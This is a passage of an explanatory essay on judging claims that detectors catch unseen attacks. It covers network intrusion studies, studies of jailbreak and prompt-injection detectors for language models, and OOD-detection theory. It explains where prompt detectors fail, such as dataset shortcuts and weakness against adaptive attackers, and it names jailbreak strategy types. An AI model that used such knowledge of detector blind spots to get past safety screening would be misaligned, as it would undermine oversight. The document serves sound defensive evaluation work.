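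The two tests differ in how far their attacks are from the training data. An altered flow is a known attack with modest changes that leave 40 of its 82 features untouched. An altered port scan therefore stays close to the port scans in the training data, and a detector can classify it by interpolation, if interpolation is defined by distance to the nearest training examples. A new attack family can differ in all 82 features. Zaro suspects that the tree models did so well on altered flows because they rely on the untouched features, but did not test this.

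Computer-vision researchers have found something similar. Zaro reports that Taori and colleagues compared hundreds of image classifiers in 2020 and found that robustness to artificial changes carried over very little to naturally different photographs. Tests on altered attacks are still worth running because attackers alter known attacks, but a report should give the results of these tests separately.

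### A second dataset and the limits of the study

Zaro repeated the experiment on a corrected release of the 2018 successor dataset, with three detectors and three seeds.

| Family left out | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 99.9% | 99.3% | 6.0% |
| Distributed denial of service | 100% | 94.3% | 40.6% |
| Port scans | 44.5% | 17.9% | 11.2% |
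| Password guessing | 100% | 100% | 7.3% |
| Botnet | 100% | 99.9% | 67.0% |
| Web attacks | 55.7% | 14.5% | 38.8% |
| Average | 83.3% | 71.0% | 28.5% |

The convolutional network again misses most attacks from families left out of training, and the tree models again detect port scans and web attacks poorly. But XGBoost caught 100% of password guessing in this dataset, compared with 4.2% in the first. Knowing an attack's family is evidently not enough to predict whether a detector will catch it without training on that family. The result also depends on how the attacker carried it out and on what else was in the training data.

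Both datasets contain staged attacks and come from the same institute. The neural networks were small and were trained for only ten passes through the data, so larger ones might do better. Zaro did not test defences that might narrow the gap, such as training on altered attacks. The study is strong evidence that results on known or altered attacks can be badly misleading, but weaker evidence about which type of detector a defender should choose.

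### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

Researchers often build training sets for prompt detectors by combining public collections, which gives a model another way to score well without learning much about attacks. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a password, and the harmless ones included office emails and general questions. The main detector was a linear probe on the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight language model.

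Ordinary cross-validation, with the prompts from all the datasets divided at random into five parts, gave the probe an AUROC of 0.996. Fomin then left one whole dataset out of training at a time, after merging two that were nearly identical in design, and the AUROC over all the left-out prompts was 0.912. The chance that a random harmless prompt outscores a random attack therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. With three other language models, the AUROC fell from at least 0.998 to between 0.829 and 0.920.

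Some of this drop may come from the way Fomin combined the results. The 0.912 was calculated from pooled scores from 17 separately trained probes, whose scales can differ. An attack scored by one probe can therefore rank below a harmless prompt scored by another, even if each probe ranks its own dataset well. The accuracy figures for individual datasets avoid this problem, but they depend on a fixed threshold of 0.5. Six datasets came with official test sets, which allow a comparison.

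| Dataset | Accuracy with other prompts from it in training | Accuracy with the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (attacks and harmless prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire (attacks and harmless prompts) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard (attacks and harmless prompts) | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset (attacks and harmless prompts) | 80.2% | 77.7% |

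The two columns use different samples of prompts, and Deepset's test set has only 116, so small differences between the columns mean little. The Enron row matters most to anyone deploying such a detector. All the emails are harmless, so any that the detector flags are false positives. The false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4% when the training data contained no Enron emails, an increase that leaving out an attack family would not have revealed.

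Results also varied with the language model. InjecAgent is a dataset of injections hidden in the output of software tools. When it was left out of training, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of its attacks, while a probe on the much smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

### How the shortcut was found

In the merged collection, six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. A model can label prompts from those eleven correctly just by recognising which dataset they came from. For example, it could learn that text formatted like an Enron email is harmless, a rule that would fail only when an attack arrived in an email.

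Fomin first checked whether the datasets were recognisable. A sparse autoencoder breaks down a language model's internal state into many features, few of which are active at once, so that they are easier to interpret. A simple classifier used these features to identify which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from, and was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. The attack detector could therefore have used this shortcut, but the result doesn't show that it did.

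The next test looked at the attack detector's own weights. Fomin retrained a detector on the same features without each dataset in turn and computed, for each feature j,

r_j = the smallest value of w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / w_j over all datasets i,

where w_j is the feature's weight after training on everything and w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight after training without dataset i. A feature whose weight falls from 2.0 to 0.4 when one dataset is missing has an r of 0.2. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had an r of 0.5 or less. For one of them, removing a single dataset left only 3% of the weight. On Gemma-3-27B, another language model, 22 of the top 50 were below the cutoff. The cutoff is arbitrary, and the share on Llama ranges from 14% to 56% for cutoffs between 0.3 and 0.7.

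Six of the 14 features were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones, so a developer who only compared these two groups would have kept them.

However, deleting all 14 features changed the AUROC on left-out datasets by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features carried much the same information, so Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. The gap also appears in datasets that contain both kinds of prompt. On five of these, accuracy in cross-validation and accuracy with the dataset left out differed by an average of 12.5 points.

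### Repairs that did not work

Fomin tried seven ways to make the detector rely less on its sources. The effects on left-out datasets were small.

| Repair | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Deleting the features that depend on one dataset (Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |
| Training the detector to hide which dataset a prompt came from | +0.4 |
| Balancing malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 |
| Giving small datasets somewhat more weight | −0.5 |
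| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Giving all datasets equal weight | −1.0 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify datasets | −1.75 |

Removing the directions that identify datasets from the model's internal representation raised detection of one set of email injections by 21.4 points and lowered detection of InjecAgent attacks by 34.4. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing, so the directions that identify datasets must also help to identify attacks. This overlap makes sense because an injection in a tool's output differs from an office email both in its source and in being an attack. If every example of an attack comes from one source, the data provides no way to separate the two.

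Classifying inputs by their distance to typical harmful and harmless examples may help slightly. Qiu and Li did this after fine-tuning a text model to place the two kinds of input far apart. In 12 tests where the classifier was trained on one dataset and applied unchanged to another, their method was 1.59 points more accurate on average than an ordinary classifier using the same text model. In Fomin's tests, a cruder version based on the average malicious and average harmless prompt scored 76.0% to 81.8%, worse than the linear probe.

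A change of source degrades detectors that count words even more. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, trained five such detectors on four sources of jailbreaks and tested them on five others. Their F1 scores were about 0.96 on the familiar sources, but none exceeded 0.43 on the new ones. One detector confidently labelled 72% of the attacks harmless, so a system that rechecks only uncertain cases would have missed them.

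### Studies with better results

In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT to distinguish jailbreaks from ordinary prompts, leaving one jailbreak strategy out of training at a time. Performance dropped only slightly on the strategies left out.

| Strategy left out | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Claiming to be a superior model | 100% |
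| Invoking an administrator mode | 100% |
| Simulating a jailbroken model | 96% |
| Playing a character | 96% |
| Appealing to ethics | 92% |

The same type of model caught 98.3% of attacks that used strategies seen in training. Hawkins and colleagues class the first three strategies in the table as privilege escalation, so when one was left out, two closely related strategies remained in training. The ethical appeals differed most from the other strategies and had the lowest detection rate. This matches Zaro's finding that every detector caught distributed denial of service when ordinary denial of service was in the training data.

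Two features of this study probably made the task easier. The jailbreaks came from only two collections, so prompts in the missing family shared a source with many of the training prompts. People had also labelled only a small part of the data by strategy, including just ten ethical appeals. Another set of BERT models labelled the rest, with an accuracy of a little over 80%, so some prompts from each missing family probably stayed in the training data under the wrong label.

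Resemblance to known attacks also mattered in the network study by Sarhan and colleagues, described earlier. van de Bijl and colleagues found that training on one attack can help a model detect another without the reverse being true. In the 2017 data, a simple probabilistic model trained on cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages, recognised password guessing on websites with an F1 of 0.967. The same type of model never exceeded 0.140 on cross-site scripting, even after training on password guessing. If one attack's examples are more varied than another's, a boundary drawn around the first may include the second, but not vice versa. Training on more kinds of attack did not always help. The best results for two denial-of-service tools came from training on a single other tool, although the researchers used the test results to identify these combinations.

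Zoppi, Ceccarelli and colleagues, in *Which Algorithm can Detect Unknown Attacks?*, seem to contradict Zaro on anomaly detection. They compared 47 algorithms on 11 datasets, creating 58 versions of the training data that each lacked one category of attack. Unsupervised algorithms, which learn without labels, almost always caught more of the attacks omitted from training than supervised algorithms, which learn from labelled examples. The supervised algorithms made fewer mistakes overall, but their advantage shrank as the omitted attacks made up more of the test data, and it had largely disappeared when that share reached about 40%.

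The studies differ mainly in how they treat false alarms. Zaro allowed every detector the same 1% false-alarm rate. Zoppi and colleagues tuned each algorithm for the best overall balance of errors, and they note that the unsupervised ones tended to raise many false alarms. A detector that raises more alarms will usually catch more new attacks. Zoppi and colleagues also compared the best of 33 unsupervised algorithms with the best of 14 supervised ones, choosing both by their results on the test data, which favours the larger group. Their results show that unsupervised methods can detect attacks that supervised ones miss, but not that they can do so with a false-alarm rate low enough for a busy network.

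### Signs of a flawed test

A detector can get a nearly perfect score when test examples leak into its training set. Majhi and colleagues trained Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter language model, on four sources of jailbreaks, and it had an F1 of 0.795 on the other five. When they trained it on a random 70% of prompts from all nine sources, its F1 on the same test was 0.997, but that training set would have included most of the test prompts. Majhi and colleagues mention that the two results are not comparable, but a reader who saw only the second would conclude that the detector identifies jailbreaks from new sources almost perfectly.

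Leaving out one dataset doesn't remove copies of its prompts from the others. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact duplicates across datasets. All the duplicates were harmless prompts, and Fomin expects removing them to widen the gap between cross-validation and the held-out test.

Training data that closely resembles the held-out attacks is harder to spot than exact copies of them. When Fomin left out each of two datasets of harmful requests in turn, accuracy on the omitted data was 71.1%. It fell to 44.6% when both were left out, because their prompts are very similar. For jailbreaks and prompt injections, leaving out the whole category changed accuracy by only about one point. Testers should therefore try both narrow and broad definitions of an attack family and report which related data remained in training.

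Small attack families give imprecise detection rates. With 32 web attacks in each test, a measured detection rate of 50% has a sampling error of about 17 percentage points either way, and Zaro draws no conclusions from that family. A large number of flows can also be misleading, because if one tool with fixed settings produced all 5,000 flows of an attack, the test covers only one way of carrying it out.

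A result from a single seed can also be due to chance. Shire and Kim trained one language model five times and each time chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on validation data. The thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, although F1 on the ordinary test data hardly changed. A single training run would not have shown that the threshold was so unstable.

F1 can be almost meaningless when a test has too few harmless inputs. Majhi and colleagues' test on new sources contained 3,196 attacks and 100 harmless prompts. If a share q of the test inputs are attacks, a detector that always raises an alarm has an F1 of 2q/(1 + q), which is 0.985 here. The best detector in their main comparison, a small language model called Mamba, scored only 0.981, and its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 40 of the 100 harmless prompts. Van de Bijl and colleagues avoid this problem by listing the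 F1 of the best strategy that ignores the input next to their results. This baseline varied from less than 0.01 to 0.55 in their data, so the same F1 could be impressive for one attack and worthless for another. Zaro mentions that Arp and colleagues' well-known 2022 catalogue of mistakes in security research includes inappropriate baselines and data snooping, where information from the test data influences the model.

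Some of the harmless test inputs should also come from sources left out of the detector's training. In Shire and Kim's tests, a detector with an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data flagged about a third of the harmless prompts on security topics taken from other public collections. Training on additional harmless prompts that resemble attacks nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts the researchers had written themselves, but many remained on those from public collections. Testing only on the researchers' own prompts would have made the added training look more effective than it was.

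## Judging claims about attacks nobody has seen

Even with a flawless held-out test, a defender can apply the result to an attack nobody has thought of only by assuming something about how that attack relates to the recorded ones. The simplest assumption is that both are random draws from the same pool of attack families, which leads to a short calculation. Theorists have also studied which other assumptions would be enough.

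### How many families a test needs

Suppose a detector misses a share q of all attack families, and a tester picks n families at random. The chance that the detector catches all n is (1 − q)ⁿ. If this chance is below 5% for some value of q, a tester who sees all n caught can reject that value with 95% confidence. The largest share that the tester can't reject is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Families left out, all caught | Upper bound on the share of families missed |
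|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A detector that caught all six of Zaro's families could therefore still miss more than a third of the pool. The bound is the worst value compatible with the result, not a forecast. If every value of q seemed equally likely before the test, a detector that caught all six would have a 1 in 8 chance of missing the next family.

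The calculation also requires a definition of "caught". If it means detecting at least 90% of a family's flows at a 1% false-positive rate, Zaro's random forest caught three families and missed three. By the same reasoning, the share of families it misses is then at most 85% and at least 15%, with 95% confidence in each bound. That range is too wide to be much use, but it does rule out the claim that the detector catches every unknown attack. A single missed family would have disproved that claim, which no number of successes could prove.

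Testing thousands of flows doesn't make up for testing too few attack families. With 5,000 flows from one family, a tester can measure the detection rate for that family to within about a percentage point, but learns nothing about other families. The random forest's detection rates for the six families have a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, so their average has a standard error of about 10 points. Treating all 14,642 test flows as independent would give a standard error of less than half a point. Collecting ten times as many flows from the same six families would barely reduce the 10-point error.

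Many test sets are large but contain few attack families. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of models that screen web requests, leaves out seven attack families in turn, but only three have at least 1,000 test attacks, and it treats the other four as case studies. Even a perfect result on the three main families would leave an upper bound of 63%.

Splitting families more finely increases n without adding much evidence. Two of the seven families in that study, Log4Shell and Shellshock, each cover attacks on a single vulnerability, while cross-site scripting is a broad technique with many variants. Closely related families, such as Zaro's two kinds of denial of service, aren't independent tests, because each stays in the training data when the tester leaves out the other. Counting those two as one would reduce Zaro's families from six to five and raise the bound for a perfect result from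 39% to 45%.

Leaving an attack family out of the defender's data may not make it new to a pretrained language model. *Escalate or Close* explains that the defender's data affect such a model only through the threshold and a rescaling of its scores that preserves their order. If the defender sets the threshold on harmless requests, the model makes the same decision about each request whichever family the tester leaves out. The family may also have appeared in the model's pretraining data, which providers don't fully document. A good result is still evidence that the model catches that family, but not that it can catch families absent from its pretraining data.

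### The pool of recorded attacks

The bound also assumes that future attack families resemble a random draw from the pool that supplied the test families. That pool contains attacks that somebody noticed, recorded and labelled in sufficient numbers, or could stage with available tools, so it probably underrepresents attacks that existing defences overlook.

Researchers may narrow the pool further when they choose what to test. Corsini and Yang, for example, left out infiltration, which their methods detected poorly. An estimate of how many unknown families a detector misses would be too low if it were based only on the remaining families.

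### An attacker doesn't choose at random

Suppose any of 20 attack families would serve an attacker's purpose, and a detector always catches 19 of them but never catches the other. Its average detection rate across the families is 95%. If attackers choose evenly among the families, 5% of attacks get through, but if they learn which family the detector misses and use only that one, every attack gets through.

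An attacker may not need long to find that family. If a detector misses 5% of a large pool, an attacker who tries families at random has a better than even chance of finding a missed one within 14 tries and a 95% chance within 59. A tester also needs 59 tries to show that the detector misses at most 5%, because both calculations use the same formula. An attacker who knows something about the detector can do better than choosing at random.

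The detection rate for the worst tested family is therefore more informative than the average. Zaro's XGBoost model, for example, caught far less password guessing than its average suggests. But an untested family may be even harder to detect. Even if new families were random draws, the next one would have a 1 in 7 chance of being harder to detect than all six tested families.

Attackers also have constraints. An attacker who wants to steal data can't do it with a port scan, each failed attempt may alert the defender, and much hostile traffic comes from automated tools that don't adapt. An average weighted by how often each attack family occurs can be a fair guide for those tools, but it is a poor one for a determined attacker. Tramèr (2022) points out in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that defences that do well on a fixed set of attacks have often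 failed against attackers who adapt to them.

### No score works against every foreign source

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that no OOD check reliably detects inputs from every foreign source, so a defender cannot avoid these problems by adding one. For essentially any score computed from one input at a time, there are foreign sources on which the check does no better than guessing, even if the score uses perfect knowledge of the harmless inputs. The proof requires only that the score gives some different inputs the same value.

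Suppose harmless users send four kinds of request. Request A makes up 40%, and B, C and D make up 20% each. The check scores each request by how rare it is, so B, C and D get the same score. If a foreign source sends A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time, its scores occur in the same proportions as those of harmless users. The check therefore flags the same share of foreign requests as of harmless ones at every threshold.

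*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends the proof to several foreign sources at once. In the example, a source that sends C instead of B would also match, so the score couldn't tell the two foreign sources apart either. A score that singles out B would separate both from harmless users, but it would miss a source that sends D instead of C.

The proof covers only checks that judge each input separately. No single request for B is unusual, but 600 in a thousand would be obvious. This is a good reason to include features that count events across many flows or prompts, as KnowML does.

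Zhang and colleagues conclude that an evaluation has to specify which foreign sources matter. They also prove that no check can be perfect if a foreign source sometimes produces inputs that harmless users could produce too. They think the well-known failures on images come instead from errors in the models. House numbers shouldn't occur in a collection of animals and vehicles, so a perfect model of that collection would give them zero probability. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password is a harder case, because the account's owner could have produced the same login.

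### When harmless examples are enough

No check works against everything, but some restrictions on the foreign data might make detection possible. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study a detector that sees only normal examples and chooses from a fixed set of rules. They call out-of-distribution detection learnable if there is a method whose error approaches that of the best rule in the set as it sees more examples, for every permitted combination of normal and foreign data.

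If any combination of normal and foreign inputs is permitted, detection is not learnable with any set of rules that offers a real choice. Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for AUROC. Detection can remain unlearnable even if foreign inputs never overlap with normal ones.

They also give an exact condition for learnability when there are finitely many possible normal distributions and the features are bounded. For each normal distribution, the set of rules must contain one that is close to the best possible both on normal inputs and on every foreign distribution that might accompany them.

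A detector with one feature illustrates the condition. Suppose harmless inputs have values between 1 and 3, and foreign inputs come from one of two distributions, either between 7 and 9 or between 0 and 0.5. If the detector can use only a single threshold, a rule that flags values above 5 catches every input from the first distribution and none from the second, while a rule that flags values below 0.7 does the opposite. No single-threshold rule catches both without flagging harmless inputs, and the detector can't learn from harmless examples which distribution the foreign inputs will come from. If the detector can flag everything outside the range from 1 to 3, one rule catches both and the condition holds.

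Now suppose the second distribution lies between 2 and 2.5. Any rule that flags those values also flags harmless inputs, so neither a more flexible set of rules nor more harmless examples help.

Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect a universal OOD detector and that different settings need different algorithms. Their theoretical results are more encouraging for images whose content and style both clearly differ from the training data's. This fits the better benchmark results on "far" data, but unknown attacks are often "near" data.

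### An undetectable gap

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove that no method can always separate non-overlapping data, even though the task may seem easy. A simplified version of their argument follows.

Suppose harmless inputs have one feature, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. They may cover the whole range or leave out a tiny gap that contains every attack. If the gap is one ten-millionth of the range, then even if harmless inputs did fall there, 10,000 harmless examples would have at least a 99.9% chance of all missing it. The examples therefore look the same in both cases. If the gap is real, a detector that accepts values there misses every attack. Since the gap could be anywhere, a detector would have to flag the entire range to be sure of catching the attacks.

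For every learning method, there is provably some non-overlapping case in which its expected error is at least α(1 − α), where α is the share of inputs that are foreign. If α is 10%, this minimum is 9%. A detector that never raises an alarm has an error of 10%, so in the worst case learning hardly helps.

Although an attack confined to such a narrow gap is artificial, the example shows why a defender can't test for non-overlap using harmless data alone, and why non-overlap wouldn't be enough even if it were certain.

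### Learning without a known sample size

Garov and Chaudhuri obtain more positive results by relaxing the definition of learning. The usual, uniform definition requires one stated number of examples to be enough for every permitted case. Non-uniform learning lets the number depend on the case. The method must eventually stop and probably be accurate when it does, but nobody can give an upper limit on the number of examples in advance.

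| Assumption about harmless and foreign inputs | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| They never overlap | Not always possible | Not always possible |
| At least a known distance separates them | Possible | Possible if the harmless region also has a known maximum size |
| They never overlap, and the density of one of them changes gradually, within a known limit | Possible | Possible if the harmless region also has a known maximum size |
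| They never overlap, and the harmless region is convex | Not always possible with two or more features | Not always possible with two or more features |
| As above, and the harmless inputs have a probability density | Possible | Not always possible with two or more features |

When attacks and harmless inputs are known to be more than τ apart, the method resembles a nearest-neighbour check. The detector accepts an input if it is within τ of any harmless example and flags everything else. It therefore misses no attacks, and its false-positive rate falls as harmless examples accumulate.

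The proof of the uniform version divides the harmless region into M small cubes. If a cube contains one harmless example, the detector accepts the whole cube. After N examples, the chance that the false-positive rate exceeds ε is at most

M·e^(−εN/M).

Suppose the harmless region is at most 1 unit across and τ is 0.1. With two features, M is about 800, and about 770,000 examples guarantee a false-positive rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. With ten features, M is about 10¹⁸. These are worst-case figures, and far fewer examples would be enough if the data were concentrated near a low-dimensional surface. A larger problem is that τ is a distance to attacks the defender hasn't seen, so no amount of harmless data can verify it.

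When the harmless region is convex, the method accepts inputs inside the convex hull of the harmless examples. Its false-positive rate falls as low as desired given enough examples, but with 82 features, that may take far more examples than any practical dataset contains.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that OOD methods work better in practice than in theory partly because benchmarks don't include an adversary who picks the worst case. They expect more positive results for average cases. Those results would help a defender whose inputs change by accident, such as a hospital with a new scanner, but would be less reassuring for a network under attack, where somebody may be looking for the worst case.

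### Straight lines and boxes

*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) connects OOD detection with the older problem of learning a category from examples of its members alone. Learning theorists often measure the flexibility of a set of rules by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. A finite VC dimension is enough for learning from examples of both members and non-members, but not from examples of members alone.

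Rules that draw a straight line across a plane and treat one side as harmless have a VC dimension of only 3, and they are easy to learn from examples of both classes. Harmless examples alone are not enough, as the earlier clock face illustrates. A straight line can separate any unrecorded time on the rim from all the recorded ones, so a connection at a new time could still be on the attack side, however many harmless connections the detector was trained on.

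Suppose each feature has a normal range, and an input is harmless exactly when all its features are within their ranges. The harmless inputs then form a box. A detector can record the lowest and highest value of each feature among the harmless examples and flag any input outside those limits. If the assumption is correct, it never misses an attack, because the box it learns is never larger than the true one.

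The number of examples required is also manageable. With d features, (2d/ε) ln(2d/δ) harmless examples are enough to keep the false-positive rate at or below ε with confidence 1 − δ, by a standard calculation. For 82 features, a rate of 1% and 95% confidence, this is about 133,000. A strong assumption thus makes an ordinary dataset sufficient where an impossible amount of data would otherwise be needed. But any attack whose features all have normal values violates the assumption, and the guarantee then doesn't apply.

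If a detector can use any region as its final rule, including one outside the original set, it can learn from harmless examples exactly when the collection of all overlaps of finitely many original rules has a finite VC dimension. Boxes meet this condition because the overlap of two boxes is another box, but regions on one side of a straight line don't, because their overlaps include polygons with any number of sides.

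The new result of Ben-David and colleagues concerns detectors that must choose a rule from the original set. The set must have a finite VC dimension, and for every sample there must be a list of rules that fit it, with a maximum length that doesn't depend on the sample. If the sample doesn't prove an input harmless, only a small share of the rules on the list may accept that input. A detector that picks a rule from the list at random will then rarely accept a given attack. For some sets of rules, detection is possible only if the detector chooses at random in this way.

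These theorems imply that a general guarantee about unseen attacks depends on an assumption about those attacks, which the defender has to justify from knowledge of how attacks work. Practical detectors can still work well without such a guarantee. Wilkie and colleagues' autoencoder, for example, had a near-perfect result on Heartbleed.

### Checking a detection claim by its consequences

A reader can sometimes spot a doubtful claim without testing the detector, by working out what else would be true if the claim were correct. Tramèr does this for detectors of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to mislead a classifier. In this work, a detector is a classifier that can reject an input instead of labelling it.

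A detector is robust at distance ε on an original input if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either rejects it or gives the correct label. Robust classification is harder because the classifier must label every version correctly. Tramèr proves that anyone with a detector robust at ε can build a classifier robust at ε/2.

Suppose an attacker changes an input x by at most ε/2 to produce z. The new classifier first runs the detector on z. If the detector gives a label, the classifier returns it. The label is correct because z is within ε of x.

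If the detector rejects z, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and returns that input's label. The search always succeeds, because x is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts x. The input it finds is within ε/2 of z, and z is within ε/2 of x, so the input is at most ε from x. The detector is robust at that distance, so the returned label is correct.

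Error-correcting codes rely on the same idea. If a sender repeats every bit three times, the only valid groups are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect one or two errors in a group, but choosing the nearest valid group corrects only a single error.

The search would usually take far too long for practical use, but it needs no additional training data. Tramèr argues that the main limit on robust classifiers seems to be data rather than computing power, so even a very slow classifier with extraordinary robustness would be surprising. A reader can therefore compare a detector's claimed performance at ε with the best known classifier's performance at ε/2.

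The published results for one detector of altered photographs included a false-positive rate of 20%, a miss rate of up to 19% and an ordinary classification error of 5%. Even if no two of these errors fell on the same image, they would add up to 44%, so the detector would be robust on at least 56% of images at a distance of 4.0. The theorem would then give a classifier that is robust on at least 56% of images at a distance of 2.0. The best classifier that Tramèr knew of was robust on 10%.

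Of 14 published defences, 12 failed this check because their claims implied classifiers much more robust than the best available at the time. Their creators had either made a major breakthrough without realising it or overestimated their detectors. Overestimation is more likely, since most had tested only fixed attacks, and later work broke several of the defences. One detector supposedly withstood changes larger than the average distance between a handwritten digit and the nearest image of a different digit. Changes that large can remove the difference the detector is supposed to recognise.

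Results that come with mathematical proofs of robustness fit the theorem much better. In one comparison, certified detectors were robust on 37% of images at a given distance, and certified classifiers on 39% at half that distance. In another, the figures were 32% and 33%. This supports using the theorem as a plausibility check, although an implausible consequence doesn't prove that a claim is false.

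The theorem concerns altered copies of known inputs, not new attack families. A port scan isn't a password-guessing attack with a few small changes, so there is no original input from which to measure ε. A detector could therefore pass the check and still miss every new family. The theorem also requires a distance measure under which the distance between two inputs is never greater than the total distance through a third.

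### What each kind of evidence supports

Anyone making a claim about unknown attacks should state the threshold, the false-positive rate and the attacks the claim covers. The table applies only if the false-positive rate was acceptable on relevant harmless inputs and the test had none of the flaws described earlier.

| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The detector catches new examples of families in its training data | It catches similar examples of those families from the same sources |
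| It catches altered copies of known attacks | It withstands the kinds and sizes of alteration tested |
| A proof or exact search finds no successful alteration within stated limits | It withstands every alteration within those limits for the inputs examined |
| It catches one family left out of training | It can catch that family, carried out in that way, given the other attacks in its training data |
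| It catches all n families left out | With 95% confidence, it misses at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n) of families, if they are random draws from the same pool |
| A pretrained model catches a family missing from the defender's data | It catches that family, which may have been in its pretraining data |
| It performs well on a dataset left out of training | It works on that additional source |
| It performs well on a later period | It coped with the changes that occurred up to then |
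| An OOD check flags several foreign datasets | It flags those datasets and probably others that differ in similar ways |
| Skilled testers who adapt to the detector fail to get past it | It withstood those testers, with the time, access and goals they had |
| A theorem guarantees detection under stated assumptions | It catches the attacks covered by the theorem wherever the assumptions hold |
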